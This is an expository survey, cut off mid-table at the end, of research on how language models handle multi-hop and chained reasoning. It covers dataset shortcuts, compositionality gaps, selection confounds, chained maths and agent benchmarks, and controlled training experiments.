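A question that joins two facts can sometimes be answered with only one of them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* using *HotpotQA*, which supplies ten paragraphs with each question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

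The researchers built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100, while the best models of the time scored about 70. Graduate students also did nearly as well without one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, they scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers withheld one of those two.

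A manual check of 100 such questions found four main groups:

- 27 needed more than one hop.
- 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a shortcut, as with the lone animal.
- 26 included redundant conditions. One described the founder of a company in detail, although the company had only one founder.
- 8 asked for a single fact stated in one sentence.

The other four had wrong or ambiguous answers. The original check of *HotpotQA* had found that more than 90 percent of questions needed several hops. The two checks covered somewhat different questions, but the lower figure also reflects the paragraphs supplied with each question. A question's depth therefore depends on the available evidence as well as its wording.

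Better distractors only partly fixed the problem. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 after the model was retrained on similar distractors.

Shortcuts also change the shape of an accuracy curve. Trivedi and colleagues compare a solver that performs all k steps, each with probability p of success, with one that answers only the last step and succeeds at rate r. The full solver succeeds at most p^k of the time, but r does not depend on k. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, performing every step is more accurate up to three hops, where it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and the shortcut is more accurate from four. A model that used whichever method worked better would level off at 70 percent, and further hops would not appear to make the questions harder.

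To make r small, the team removed the bridge entity's name from each second question and trained models to answer what was left. The team discarded any question the models could still answer, because it didn't need the first hop. Only 26.5 percent of the second questions remained. The team also discarded first questions that models could answer without their paragraph, and chose distractors from other questions' paragraphs. On the finished dataset, a model restricted to one paragraph scored about 30 points lower than on earlier datasets. The best full model scored about 50, compared with 78 for people.

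A filter like this removes only the shortcuts its test model can find. Trivedi and colleagues retrained their test models on the finished dataset and found that about a fifth of its second questions would have failed the same check. The rules for 2WikiMultiHopQA had left even more shortcuts. A single-hop model solved about 80 percent of its questions, though roughly half were comparisons, for which guessing often works. Ho and colleagues put the questions the model solved into the training set and built the test set from the rest.

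### Hints in the wording

A question's wording can also reveal how to answer it. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduces the WebDetective benchmark, distinguishes two kinds of hint. Path-hinting spells out the steps, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", so the solver only has to carry out the listed lookups. Specification-hinting describes the answer through constraints that fit one person, such as a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. A solver can look for someone who meets the constraints without following any chain.

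WebDetective instead uses the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" and removes the direct route to the answer from its copy of Wikipedia, so a model can find each name only on the previous person's page. The intended route goes from Kane to his brother, to the brother's stepmother and then to her husband. A longer route doesn't lengthen the question, whereas a path hint adds a phrase for every hop.

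A model that remembers the father's name does not need to work it out. The researchers therefore kept only questions that a strong model, Qwen3-235B, could answer when given all the evidence, but not from memory or with any one piece of evidence missing. The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, solved 56 percent of the 200 questions. Searching is part of the difficulty, but GPT-5 had all the evidence it needed, from the pages it visited or from memory, on 79 percent of the questions and answered only 50.5 percent correctly.

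### Testing each fact separately

The most direct way to rule out missing knowledge is to ask for each fact separately and keep only the questions whose facts the model knows. Any remaining failures are failures to combine those facts. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model misses although it answers each part correctly. Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 with two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that GPT-3 models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall one at a time, according to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), which also found gaps in newer models. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18 percent on two-hop questions whose parts the model had answered correctly.

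The size of the gap depends on whether researchers divide by all questions or only by those where the model knows both facts. If a model knows both facts in 60 of 100 questions and misses 24 of those 60, the gap is 24 percent by the first method and 40 percent by the second. The second figure is the better measure of composition because it doesn't shrink when a model knows fewer facts.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied this control in *Omanic* to 967 multiple-choice questions, each with four hops, some arithmetic and four answer options. Even when models answered all four steps correctly when asked separately, they got the full question right only about 60 percent of the time without a reasoning trace. Reasoning traces added 22 percentage points. When models got three of the four steps wrong, traces made almost no difference, since writing out the steps cannot supply facts the model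 lacks.

These results also show that multiplying step accuracies can hide a failure to combine known facts, because a model can guess or eliminate among the four options. GPT-5.4 scored 49 percent on the full questions, above the 42 percent product of its direct accuracies on the four steps (86, 87, 85 and 66 percent). If it knew all four steps in 42 percent of cases and succeeded in 60 percent of those, like the average model, those cases would contribute only 25 points. The other 24 points would come from questions where it got at least one step wrong.

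The fourth step was also the hardest when models received the correct answers to the first three. When models answered directly, their average error rate on this step was about 28 percent with correct earlier answers and 33 percent with their own. Most of the drop in accuracy at the fourth step therefore came from the step itself. In one example, the fourth step is to name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which requires subtraction and knowledge of founding dates.

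### How the known-facts check selects famous topics

Keeping only facts the model knows removes one confound but introduces another. Suppose half of all chains concern famous topics, where the model knows each fact with probability 0.95, and the other half concern obscure topics, where the probability is 0.6.

| Hops | Chains with every fact known | Share of those about famous topics |
|---|---|---|
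| 1 | 78 | 61 |
| 2 | 63 | 71 |
| 4 | 47 | 86 |
| 6 | 39 | 94 |

The long chains that pass the check are mostly about famous topics, while the short ones are more mixed. If models combine famous facts more easily, this selection makes the decline with depth look smaller than it is.

The check also means that each model is tested on different questions, which can reverse a ranking through Simpson's paradox. A model that knows only famous chains can outscore one that does better on those chains but is also tested on obscure ones. Yang and colleagues, who built the SOCRATES dataset of two-hop questions, warn against such comparisons and use only questions whose facts all the compared models know. This makes the comparison fair, but if a weak model is included, only questions about very famous facts may remain.

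### Invented names and rewritten questions

Replacing real names with invented ones prevents a model from recalling the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, did this for existing questions while trying to preserve each question's reasoning graph, the pattern of links between its entities. A language model replaces each entity in the question, answer and documents with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one band with another. Their program discards a rewrite if the graph has changed or if a model answers correctly without the documents in any of three attempts.

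The researchers tested 74 *HotpotQA* questions before and after rewriting. The last column below uses the correction for guessing, but to correct for recall from memory instead. It gives an estimate of how often a model correctly answers questions with the documents that it can't answer without them, assuming it still gets the remembered ones right.

| Model and version | Without documents | With the right documents | Estimated success on questions not remembered |
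|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 50 | 84 | 68 |
| GPT-5, rewritten | 1 | 43 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original | 46 | 93 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | 14 | 73 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 31 | 81 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten | 4 | 51 | 49 |

Rewriting removed nearly all of GPT-5's ability to answer from memory. But the last column also falls by 18 to 26 points, so full recall of the answers does not explain the whole drop. Familiar names may help a model follow a text even when it can't answer from memory, or the rewriting may have introduced ambiguities and errors.

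Liu and colleagues say their method preserves difficulty because the graphs match and because accuracy fell when they rewired the links between the same entities. That drop shows that structure can affect accuracy, but questions with matching structures can still differ in difficulty. The results with the right documents suggest that the rewritten questions are harder.

### ImplicitHop: facts in memory and in the prompt

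In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how models handle chains of one to six hops when they must recall the facts and when the prompt supplies them. The benchmark, released in October 2026, uses 30 Wikidata relations that each have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. A typical two-hop question is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" A program builds the chains by following random links between popular entities, and keeps 200 of each length. It rejects a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in it, or if an earlier entity's name contains the name of a later one.

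The researchers tested open models with reasoning turned off, so every answer was direct, under three conditions:

- **Memory only:** the prompt contains no facts, and a model gets only those chains whose facts it has recalled correctly one at a time.
- **Prompt only:** the prompt states the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that use the same relations.
- **Both:** the prompt states the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

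The study tested fifteen models, and its detailed results for fact chains cover DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. At two hops, all three answered every question correctly when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, but only 37 to 64 percent from memory. At three hops, they still scored at least 94 percent from the prompt. From four hops onwards, they scored at most 12 percent from memory. At six hops, they scored 2 to 6 percent from memory, 4 to 29 percent from the prompt, and 36 to 71 percent with both.

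The gap at two hops seems to come from difficulty using one recalled fact to retrieve another before answering. Missing facts cannot explain it, because the models had recalled each fact separately. A general inability to combine two facts cannot explain it either, because the models did so perfectly when the prompt supplied the facts. This explanation is supported by analyses that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises, in which models often retrieved the bridge entity internally but their higher layers then failed to use it. The known-facts check probably makes the gap look smaller, since it favours chains about famous entities in the memory condition.

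Combining facts from the prompt also has a limit. Kimi scored 99 percent at three hops, 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six. At the per-step accuracy implied by its three-hop score, it would have scored 98 percent at six hops, so a constant error rate can't explain the drop. The model's fixed number of layers could explain it, but context length is again a confound, because with 16 decoys a two-hop question comes with 34 facts and a six-hop question with 102.

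Real names helped more than adding a second source of facts would suggest. At six hops, the best prompt-only and memory-only scores add up to 35 percent, but every model scored at least 36 percent with both sources. A model may recall part of a chain and read the rest. Real names may also allow a shortcut, because knowing roughly when and where a film was made can rule out some of the decoys' answers. The invented names were meant to block such shortcuts, so the scores with both sources may overstate how well models follow six links.

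Detkov and colleagues also tested all fifteen models on random networks of 50 to 60 points, listed in the prompt as pairs of connected labels. Questions at different depths used the same networks, so prompt length did not grow with depth. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but named a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. The other twelve models followed the same pattern.

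The same three models had answered every two-hop question about fact chains correctly when the facts were in the prompt. Each relation in a chain leads to one entity, but a two-hop question about the networks involves a search, because a point has three neighbours on average and the solver has to exclude any point that also has a shorter route.

### When the middle answer is a country or a year

Accuracy can vary greatly even among plain two-hop chains. Yang and colleagues asked 41 models to directly answer the questions in SOCRATES, a 2024 dataset of 7,232 questions of 17 kinds. The best two models did well when the middle answer was a country and badly when it was a year.

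| Model | Country as middle answer | Year as middle answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 6 | 8 |

These percentages count only questions whose two facts the model knew. One question with a country in the middle asks for the national anthem of the country where a given university is located. One with a year in the middle asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. The overall scores are low because about 96 percent of the questions have a year in the middle. A different mix could have produced almost any average between 6 and 85 percent without any change in depth.

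With a reasoning trace, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 8 to 93 percent, and the type of middle answer mattered far less. The models could therefore carry out both steps when they wrote the year down. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data, which would make the difference between types of middle answer partly an effect of familiarity. They also found that a smaller model, Mistral 7B, formed an internal representation of the middle answer more often when that answer was a country. Training experiments can test this explanation by controlling which facts appear together. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts about some people with 97 percent accuracy but still failed to combine them.

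SOCRATES uses a search of about 4.8 billion documents to filter out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. It then tests each model on a version of the question with the key information missing, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "the person" was born. If the model still gives the right answer, SOCRATES excludes the question for that model, because the model's original answer could have been a guess.

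Without these controls, scores on a similar set of questions were about three times as high. The researchers also found that in 85 percent of the celebrity questions from Press and colleagues, the subject and answer appeared together in one public training corpus. This makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that a model used it. The filter also tends to remove famous people and places, because they appear in more documents. Some of the threefold difference may therefore arise because the remaining facts are less familiar, rather than because shortcuts are blocked.

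### Direct answers from newer models

Models have since become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's direct answers were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The time people need for questions that frontier models get right half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks include mathematics and coding as well as recall, so the trend can't be converted into a number of hops.

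Questions like the one that leads from Tesla's age at death to radon give a more specific measure. Most of them pass through a number, the kind of middle answer that the best models in SOCRATES failed on. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent at two hops and 34 percent at three when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 as filler, and 46 and 18 percent without them. The filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more token positions at which to compute. At four hops, every model in that test was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 97 percent of the questions right with a reasoning trace, so the facts were not too obscure for a strong model.

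Better-known facts did not help every model on these questions. On a two-hop set chosen to be more familiar, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53. Facts that seem familiar to a test's writer may not be the ones a particular model recalls most easily.

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains of facts. In one series of questions, the shortest version asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Each longer version adds one more lookup at the start, so the model must first work out that the city is Belgrade.

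| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The Danube, to identify the capital | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| Ulm, to identify the river | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| Albert Einstein, to identify Ulm | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Both models answered with no reasoning tokens. Every version ends with the same steps, so comparing them controls for more than comparing unrelated questions would. Einstein's birthplace is well known, yet adding it to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62 to 20 percent, which suggests that the extra step itself caused the drop. However, the evidence comes from repeated attempts at a single chain, and another chain of the same length could be much easier or harder.

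## Chained tasks whose parts are also scored alone

A model can fail a chain of problems because the parts are hard or because joining them adds difficulty. To tell which, researchers score each part alone, join the parts so that later ones need earlier results, and compare the chain's accuracy with the product of the parts' accuracies. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, it should solve a chain of the two 72 percent of the time, provided that joining them adds no difficulty and success on one doesn't affect success on the other. This is the compounding law with a measured accuracy for each part instead of a fitted p. Researchers have to multiply the accuracies of the individual parts, because multiplying averages brings back the distortion from mixing easy and hard questions.

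A score below 72 percent means that joining the parts lowers accuracy. A score above it can mean that the model repairs some errors, that failures on the two parts tend to occur in the same attempts, or that the grader does not check every part. Any of these can offset a loss from joining, so joining may lower accuracy even when the chain scores exactly 72 percent.

### Chains of grade-school problems

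*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the test, which pairs word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the answer is 6. The second says Peter's locker is X cubic inches, where X is the first answer, and asks for the size of Timothy's locker, which is eight times as big.

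Each model attempted 1,200 pairs, the first problems alone, and the second problems alone with X filled in. The gap is the accuracy on pairs minus the product of the other two accuracies. It was negative for most models, and in four model families it was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper model as for the more expensive one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored above 80 percent on the much harder MATH benchmark but solved fewer than 60 percent of these pairs.

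Most models did about as well on the second problems, which had new numbers, as on the originals, so memorised answers do not explain the gap. Placing an unrelated problem before the second one made little difference. Accuracy dropped when the second problem needed the first answer, even when the model had already found that answer, so the dependence itself caused trouble for these models. Some models also did worse on the first problem when another followed it in the prompt, although the first problem does not depend on any other.

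Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, extended the chains to five GSM8K problems and tested Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model.

| Problems in chain | Product of the parts | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 69 | 35 |
| 3 | 57 | 20 |
| 4 | 47 | 7 |
| 5 | 39 | 4 |

They describe the shortfall by adding a factor σ to the compounding law. If s(j) is the chance that everything is still correct after problem j, then

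s(j) = p · σ(j) · s(j − 1),

where p is the accuracy on single problems and σ(j) is the reliability of whatever a chain demands beyond solving its parts, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The measured accuracies give σ values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems. Joining was therefore costly at every length, but these values show no steady decline as the chain grows. Some links also add arithmetic that the single problems lack, such as multiplying the previous answer by ten, though that could hardly halve the score.

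### Chains of competition problems

*R-Horizon* (2025) applies the test to 25 reasoning models, with chains of up to 16 problems from MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) or five from the AIME, an American high-school competition. It replaces a number in each later problem with a placeholder, defined as the previous answer plus a constant. The constant is chosen so that a correct previous answer gives the original number, which makes each part of the chain the same problem that the model attempted alone. This is a fairer comparison than changing the numbers, but a model that has memorized the original problem can fill in the missing number without solving the previous one.

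All the answers in a chain have to be right. The products below use each model's average accuracy, so they are approximate.

| Model and test | One problem | Product for five | Measured for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7 | 72 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 67 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 51 | 24.6 |

Qwen3's accuracy on chained problems nearly matches the product of its single-problem accuracies for the 2024 problems but falls 38 points below it for the 2025 ones, although its single-problem accuracy is almost the same in both years. The drop in accuracy from chaining problems therefore depends on more than the model and the number of problems. The older problems may be more familiar. Each year's competition also has only 30 problems, so a few awkward ones can affect many chains.

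As the chains grew, most of the additional errors occurred within individual problems, and models still made relatively few mistakes in passing a number from one problem to the next. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. The shortfall may therefore come more from how models divide their effort over a long task than from the links between problems.

The accuracy a model loses when problems are chained can change even when its accuracy on single problems barely does. R1-Qwen-7B initially solved 93.6 percent of single MATH500 problems and 11.8 percent of eight-problem chains. If it had solved each chained problem independently at its single-problem rate, it would have solved 59 percent of the chains. After reinforcement learning on single problems, it solved 95.6 percent of single problems and 8.4 percent of the chains. After reinforcement learning on four-problem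 chains, it solved 94.6 percent and 50.6 percent, and the second figure was much closer to the 64 percent expected from its single-problem rate.

### A proposed law of multiplicative accuracy

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* also tests whether real models follow its proposed law that accuracies on unrelated questions multiply. It joins the MATH500 problems into 250 pairs from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, and asks for both answers in order. Ten reasoning models attempted every problem and every pair eight times. The measure of deviation is

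D = Σ |ln a₁₂ − (ln a₁ + ln a₂)| / Σ |ln a₁ + ln a₂|,

where a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two problems, a₁₂ is its accuracy on the pair, and the sums run over all pairs. A model that followed the law exactly would have a D of zero. The ten models ranged from 0.69 to 2.37.

A model's accuracy on a pair of problems can fall below the product of its accuracies on the two problems alone. For one pair, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved each problem alone in all eight attempts but solved the pair in only two of eight. It wrote about 5,700 tokens of reasoning for the two problems separately and about 730 for the pair. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the reasoning for a pair was about as long as the reasoning for its two problems combined. Afterwards it solved this pair in seven of eight attempts, and the model's D fell from 2.37 to 0.69.

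Neither problem in an unlinked pair needs the other's answer, so pairing them adds operations but requires no deeper reasoning than the deeper problem does alone. If a model scores lower on the pair than its scores on the separate problems predict, dependence between the problems cannot be the cause. Models probably neglect problems in dependent chains in the same way, and without unlinked pairs for comparison, the resulting errors would look like an effect of depth.

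D ranks models poorly because it grows when the parts are easy. A model that scores 95 percent on each part and 85 percent on pairs is 5 points below the product of its part scores and has a D of about 0.58. A model that scores 60 percent on each part and 26 percent on pairs is 10 points below the product but has a D of only about 0.32. Chance also inflates D. If a model's true accuracy on a pair is 25 percent, it will succeed on exactly two of eight attempts only 31 percent of the time, and any other number counts as a deviation.

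*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* reports that eight models got both answers right in only 2 to 20 percent of single attempts on the same 250 pairs. DeepSeek-R1-7B did so in 2.4 percent, although it solves 87 percent of MATH500 problems when they are posed alone, which predicts about 75 percent for pairs. Such a large gap probably has causes other than reasoning, such as errors in extracting two answers from one response. In the paper's own runs, the two answers also had to share a limit of 10,240 tokens.

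### When a part counts as solved

The definition of a solved part can by itself create a gap between scores on the parts and on the whole task. Suppose a model solves each of two parts 20 percent of the time, and combining them adds no difficulty. If a part counts as solved after one success in eight attempts, the model passes both parts 69 percent of the time, because it can solve them in different attempts. The whole task requires solving both in the same attempt, which happens 4 percent of the time, so the model succeeds at least once in eight attempts only 28 percent of the time.

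*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-in-eight rule. A strong model divided 354 mathematics problems into intermediate results, and six other models tried to find each result separately. They also attempted each whole problem without help, with a list of the intermediate results to find, and with that list plus the correct values. In 33 to 48 percent of problems, depending on the model, it found every intermediate result separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the correct values. The range fell to 24 to 37 percent when the researchers removed apparent grading errors.

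With the values supplied, the model no longer has to find every part in one attempt, so the one-in-eight rule can't fully explain these failures. But the models never attempted the last step alone, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that couldn't do that step would look as if it had failed to combine the others. The researchers also selected problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed as a whole after solving every intermediate part, so the percentages don't describe mathematics problems in general.

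### APIFlow-Bench: chains that beat the product

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on chained tasks that are far higher than the product of the scores on their parts. The benchmark, from the software company Postman, tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Here the tools are simulated APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data and actions from one another. In one task, a nightly download has failed because an access token expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading, and report its value and reference number.

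The benchmark has 467 tasks in 13 simulated settings, called worlds: 241 single subtasks and 226 chains. The longest chains have 20 subtasks in eleven of the worlds, and 5 and 14 in the other two. Each subtask starts from the state left by a solution to the previous one. Before admitting a subtask, the researchers checked that its grader accepted a reference solution and rejected both an empty attempt and corrupted evidence. A model also had to solve the subtask at least three times in ten. A reviewer later found six flaws in the finished grader, which the researchers fixed. One was that an agent could read a total from a summary page without going through the records.

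A run passes if the required data came from the right API response and the final answer matches the reference field by field. Nineteen models attempted every task five times. They passed 92.9 percent of single subtasks and 60.9 percent of 20-part chains.

In two of the eleven worlds, no model ever passed the 20-part chain. The grader in those worlds checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention, but a reference solution passes, and the researchers leave open whether the chains are unfair or just too hard. Without those two worlds, the chain score is 74.4 percent, while the score predicted by multiplying the subtasks' separate scores for each model and world is 41.4 percent. For chains of two subtasks, the measured and predicted scores agreed at about 84 percent.

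The researchers conclude that independent errors at each step cannot explain these results, though they acknowledge that selective grading may account for part of the gap. An agent receives one overall goal, and the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. By design, few subtasks are linked this way. Many agents evidently skipped parts of the chain, since half of the successful 20-part runs in the nine worlds used 14 calls or fewer, less than one per subtask. If all 20 subtasks were equally hard, having to complete only about seven of them would raise the predicted score from 41 to 74 percent.

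The product may also be too low because one of the subtasks, when scored alone, was never solved by any model. This makes the product zero for every chain that includes that subtask, even if the chain's grader never checks it.

The average also hides large differences between worlds. The table groups the 20-part runs using the paper's figures for individual worlds.

| Worlds | Runs | Passed | Share passed |
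|---|---|---|---|
| Two that no model passed | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Two with mostly rejected final answers | 190 | 21 | 11 |
| The other seven | 665 | 615 | 92 |
| All eleven | 1,045 | 636 | 61 |

In seven worlds, models did about as well overall on 20-part chains as on single subtasks. Nearly all of the decline came from the other four worlds. In the two worlds with mostly rejected answers, all but two of the 169 failed runs put the system into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Across the nine worlds that some model passed, 77 percent of failed runs failed this way.

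A confusing request at the end of the chain could cause an error that appears only in the final answer, and it would cause the same error without the 19 subtasks before it. Such an error is not a failure to carry a result from one subtask to the next. Chains of different lengths end in different subtasks, so the natural check is to compare each chain with its own last subtask scored alone.

The benchmark has too few worlds to rank the models on long chains, where their margins of error all overlap. The models differ more clearly in consistency. Over the whole benchmark, they solved between 85 and 92 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts, but between 42 and 86 percent all five times.

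### ProgramDistill: restoring features that depend on one another

Accuracy falls much more steeply in *ProgramDistill*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026). An agent receives a working web application whose code it can't see, and an editable copy with some features missing. It has to learn how the missing features behave by using the working version in a browser, then rewrite them in the copy. Restoration depth is the number of missing features along a chain of prerequisites. In a project-planning application, for example, a user has to log in before creating a board, and create a board before editing a card on it.

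An automated system found 1,975 features in 26 applications and recorded the browser actions that demonstrate each one. It then removed the code behind a feature and checked that the feature stopped working, that its prerequisites still worked, and that restoring the code fixed the feature. Deeper tasks combine several of these removals. Nine models attempted 300 tasks with depths from one to eight, and a task counted as solved only if the whole chain of features worked.

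Average success fell from 83.4 percent at depth one to 23.1 percent at depth eight. The paper does not calculate the product of the parts' success rates, but the depth-one scores allow a rough estimate.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth-1 score to the eighth power | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 72 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 51 | 32 |
| Average of nine models | 83 | 23 | 23 |

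The three strongest models all score well below what compounding predicts for them, even though the averages across models seem to fit it perfectly. The averages hide this shortfall because averaging the scores of strong and weak models before taking the eighth power makes the prediction too low.

Even the predictions for single models are uncertain. There are only 50 depth-one tasks, and they are not the parts of the depth-eight tasks. A model with a true success rate of 94.6 percent would solve all 50 about one time in sixteen, and its predicted score at depth eight would be 64 percent, the same as Astra's actual score. Testing whether a long chain's score matches the product of its parts' scores therefore requires very precise scores for the parts.

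Deeper tasks also had longer prompts. The median prompt per step grew from 47,500 tokens at depth one to 107,500 at depth eight. Kim and colleagues grouped runs by average prompt length to see whether longer prompts explained the decline.

| Average prompt length in tokens | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 | 83 | 52 | 24 |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77 | 40 | 23 |
| 120,000–200,000 | 55 | 33 | 23 |

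Success falls with depth in every group, so longer prompts probably don't fully explain the drop. An experiment that set the length in advance would give stronger evidence, because here the length depends partly on what the agent does. The history grows long when an agent struggles with a simple repair and stays short when it gives up early on a deep one. The mix of models within a group may also vary with depth.

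As restoration depth rises from one to eight, the amount of code to restore also grows 9.3-fold and the number of browser actions in the tests 10.7-fold. Agents put less effort into each missing feature at greater depth, looking at the working application about 35 times per feature at depth one and about 8 times at depth eight. All-or-nothing scoring also makes scores fall more steeply with depth. Opus 5 fully solved 63 percent of tasks with more than one missing feature, but scored 71 percent on them with partial credit.

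Restoration depth is also closer to an operation count than to reasoning depth, in that much of the repair could be done in any order. A user has to log in before editing a card, but a programmer can often write the card-editing code without first repairing the login. The features do depend on one another when the test runs, and the agent may need the earlier ones to check its work. Removing eight unrelated features of similar size from the same application would show how much of the decline comes from the amount of work and how much from the dependence between features.

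## Experiments that control what the model was trained on

A public model may have been trained on thousands of eight-step problems or on none, and nobody outside the company that built it can tell. If it fails at eight steps, the cause could be the length of the chain or a lack of training on such problems. Researchers who train a model themselves know which facts and depths were in its training data. They usually train it on shallow problems, check that it solves new problems of the same depth, and then test it on deeper ones. The version of RuleTaker's model trained only on lookups was an early example.

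### *Faith and Fate*

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Faith and Fate*. They used three tasks: multiplication, logic-grid puzzles, and picking the numbers with the highest sum from a list when no two may be neighbours. They drew each problem as a computation graph, which shows the steps and how they depend on each other. To multiply 49 by 7, a solver works out 7 × 9 = 63, keeps the 3, carries the 6, works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to make 343. That takes six operations, but the reasoning depth is four, because the longest chain of dependent steps is working out 7 × 9, carrying the 6, adding it to 28, and joining 34 and 3.

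The team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two. The model became almost perfect on new problems within that range, but its accuracy dropped sharply on problems with deeper or wider graphs. The same pattern appeared when the team trained it on written-out working, and when they ran the training for much longer, with 60 passes through the data at a cost of $50,000.

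Dziri and colleagues conclude that such models match pieces of a problem to pieces that appeared in training instead of applying a general method. Their main evidence is that partial computations from correctly answered problems appeared in the training data much more often than those from wrongly answered ones. This is only a correlation, and it follows partly from how they counted matches. They searched the training data for the computations that the model wrote, and a step with a wrong result can't appear in a training set of correct solutions. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model used a general method and sometimes made mistakes.

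They also sorted the errors into local errors, where the model gets a step wrong despite correct inputs, and propagation errors, where it does a step correctly on wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they take as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. But one local error makes every later value that depends on it wrong, so propagation errors would outnumber local ones even in a solver that combined steps perfectly.

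The paper's theory is a version of the compounding law that allows for lucky recoveries. If each step has error rate ε, and a wrong chain returns to the right value with probability at most c per step, then accuracy on long chains can't stay above c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery rate of 0.1 percent, that limit is about 9 percent. A model that checks its work can have a much higher c.

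### What has held up since 2023

Language models have become much better at multiplication. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most current models solve more than 90 percent of them without any reasoning text, though five-digit problems are still too hard for frontier models without it. On a test that checks the first 15 significant digits, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 14 percent with minimal reasoning and 98 percent with maximal reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50 percent up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15.

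*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) repeated the central observation in tiny models trained on a narrow range of problems. The models were nearly perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed outside it, especially on deeper problems. Reasoning traces almost always helped them generalise, whereas *Faith and Fate* found no such benefit beyond the trained range.

### The cost of learning more hops

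In both kinds of experiment, a deeper problem is also an unfamiliar one. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, instead trained models on questions with the same number of hops as the test questions, and measured how much training each number of hops required. They invented 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on every fact about every person and a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model then had to answer new questions without writing out intermediate steps.

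The model learned the two-hop task almost perfectly from 20,000 questions, but its accuracy stayed below 3 percent when it was trained on the same number of three- or four-hop questions. The table gives the smallest training set, among the sizes tried, that brought accuracy above 80 percent.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
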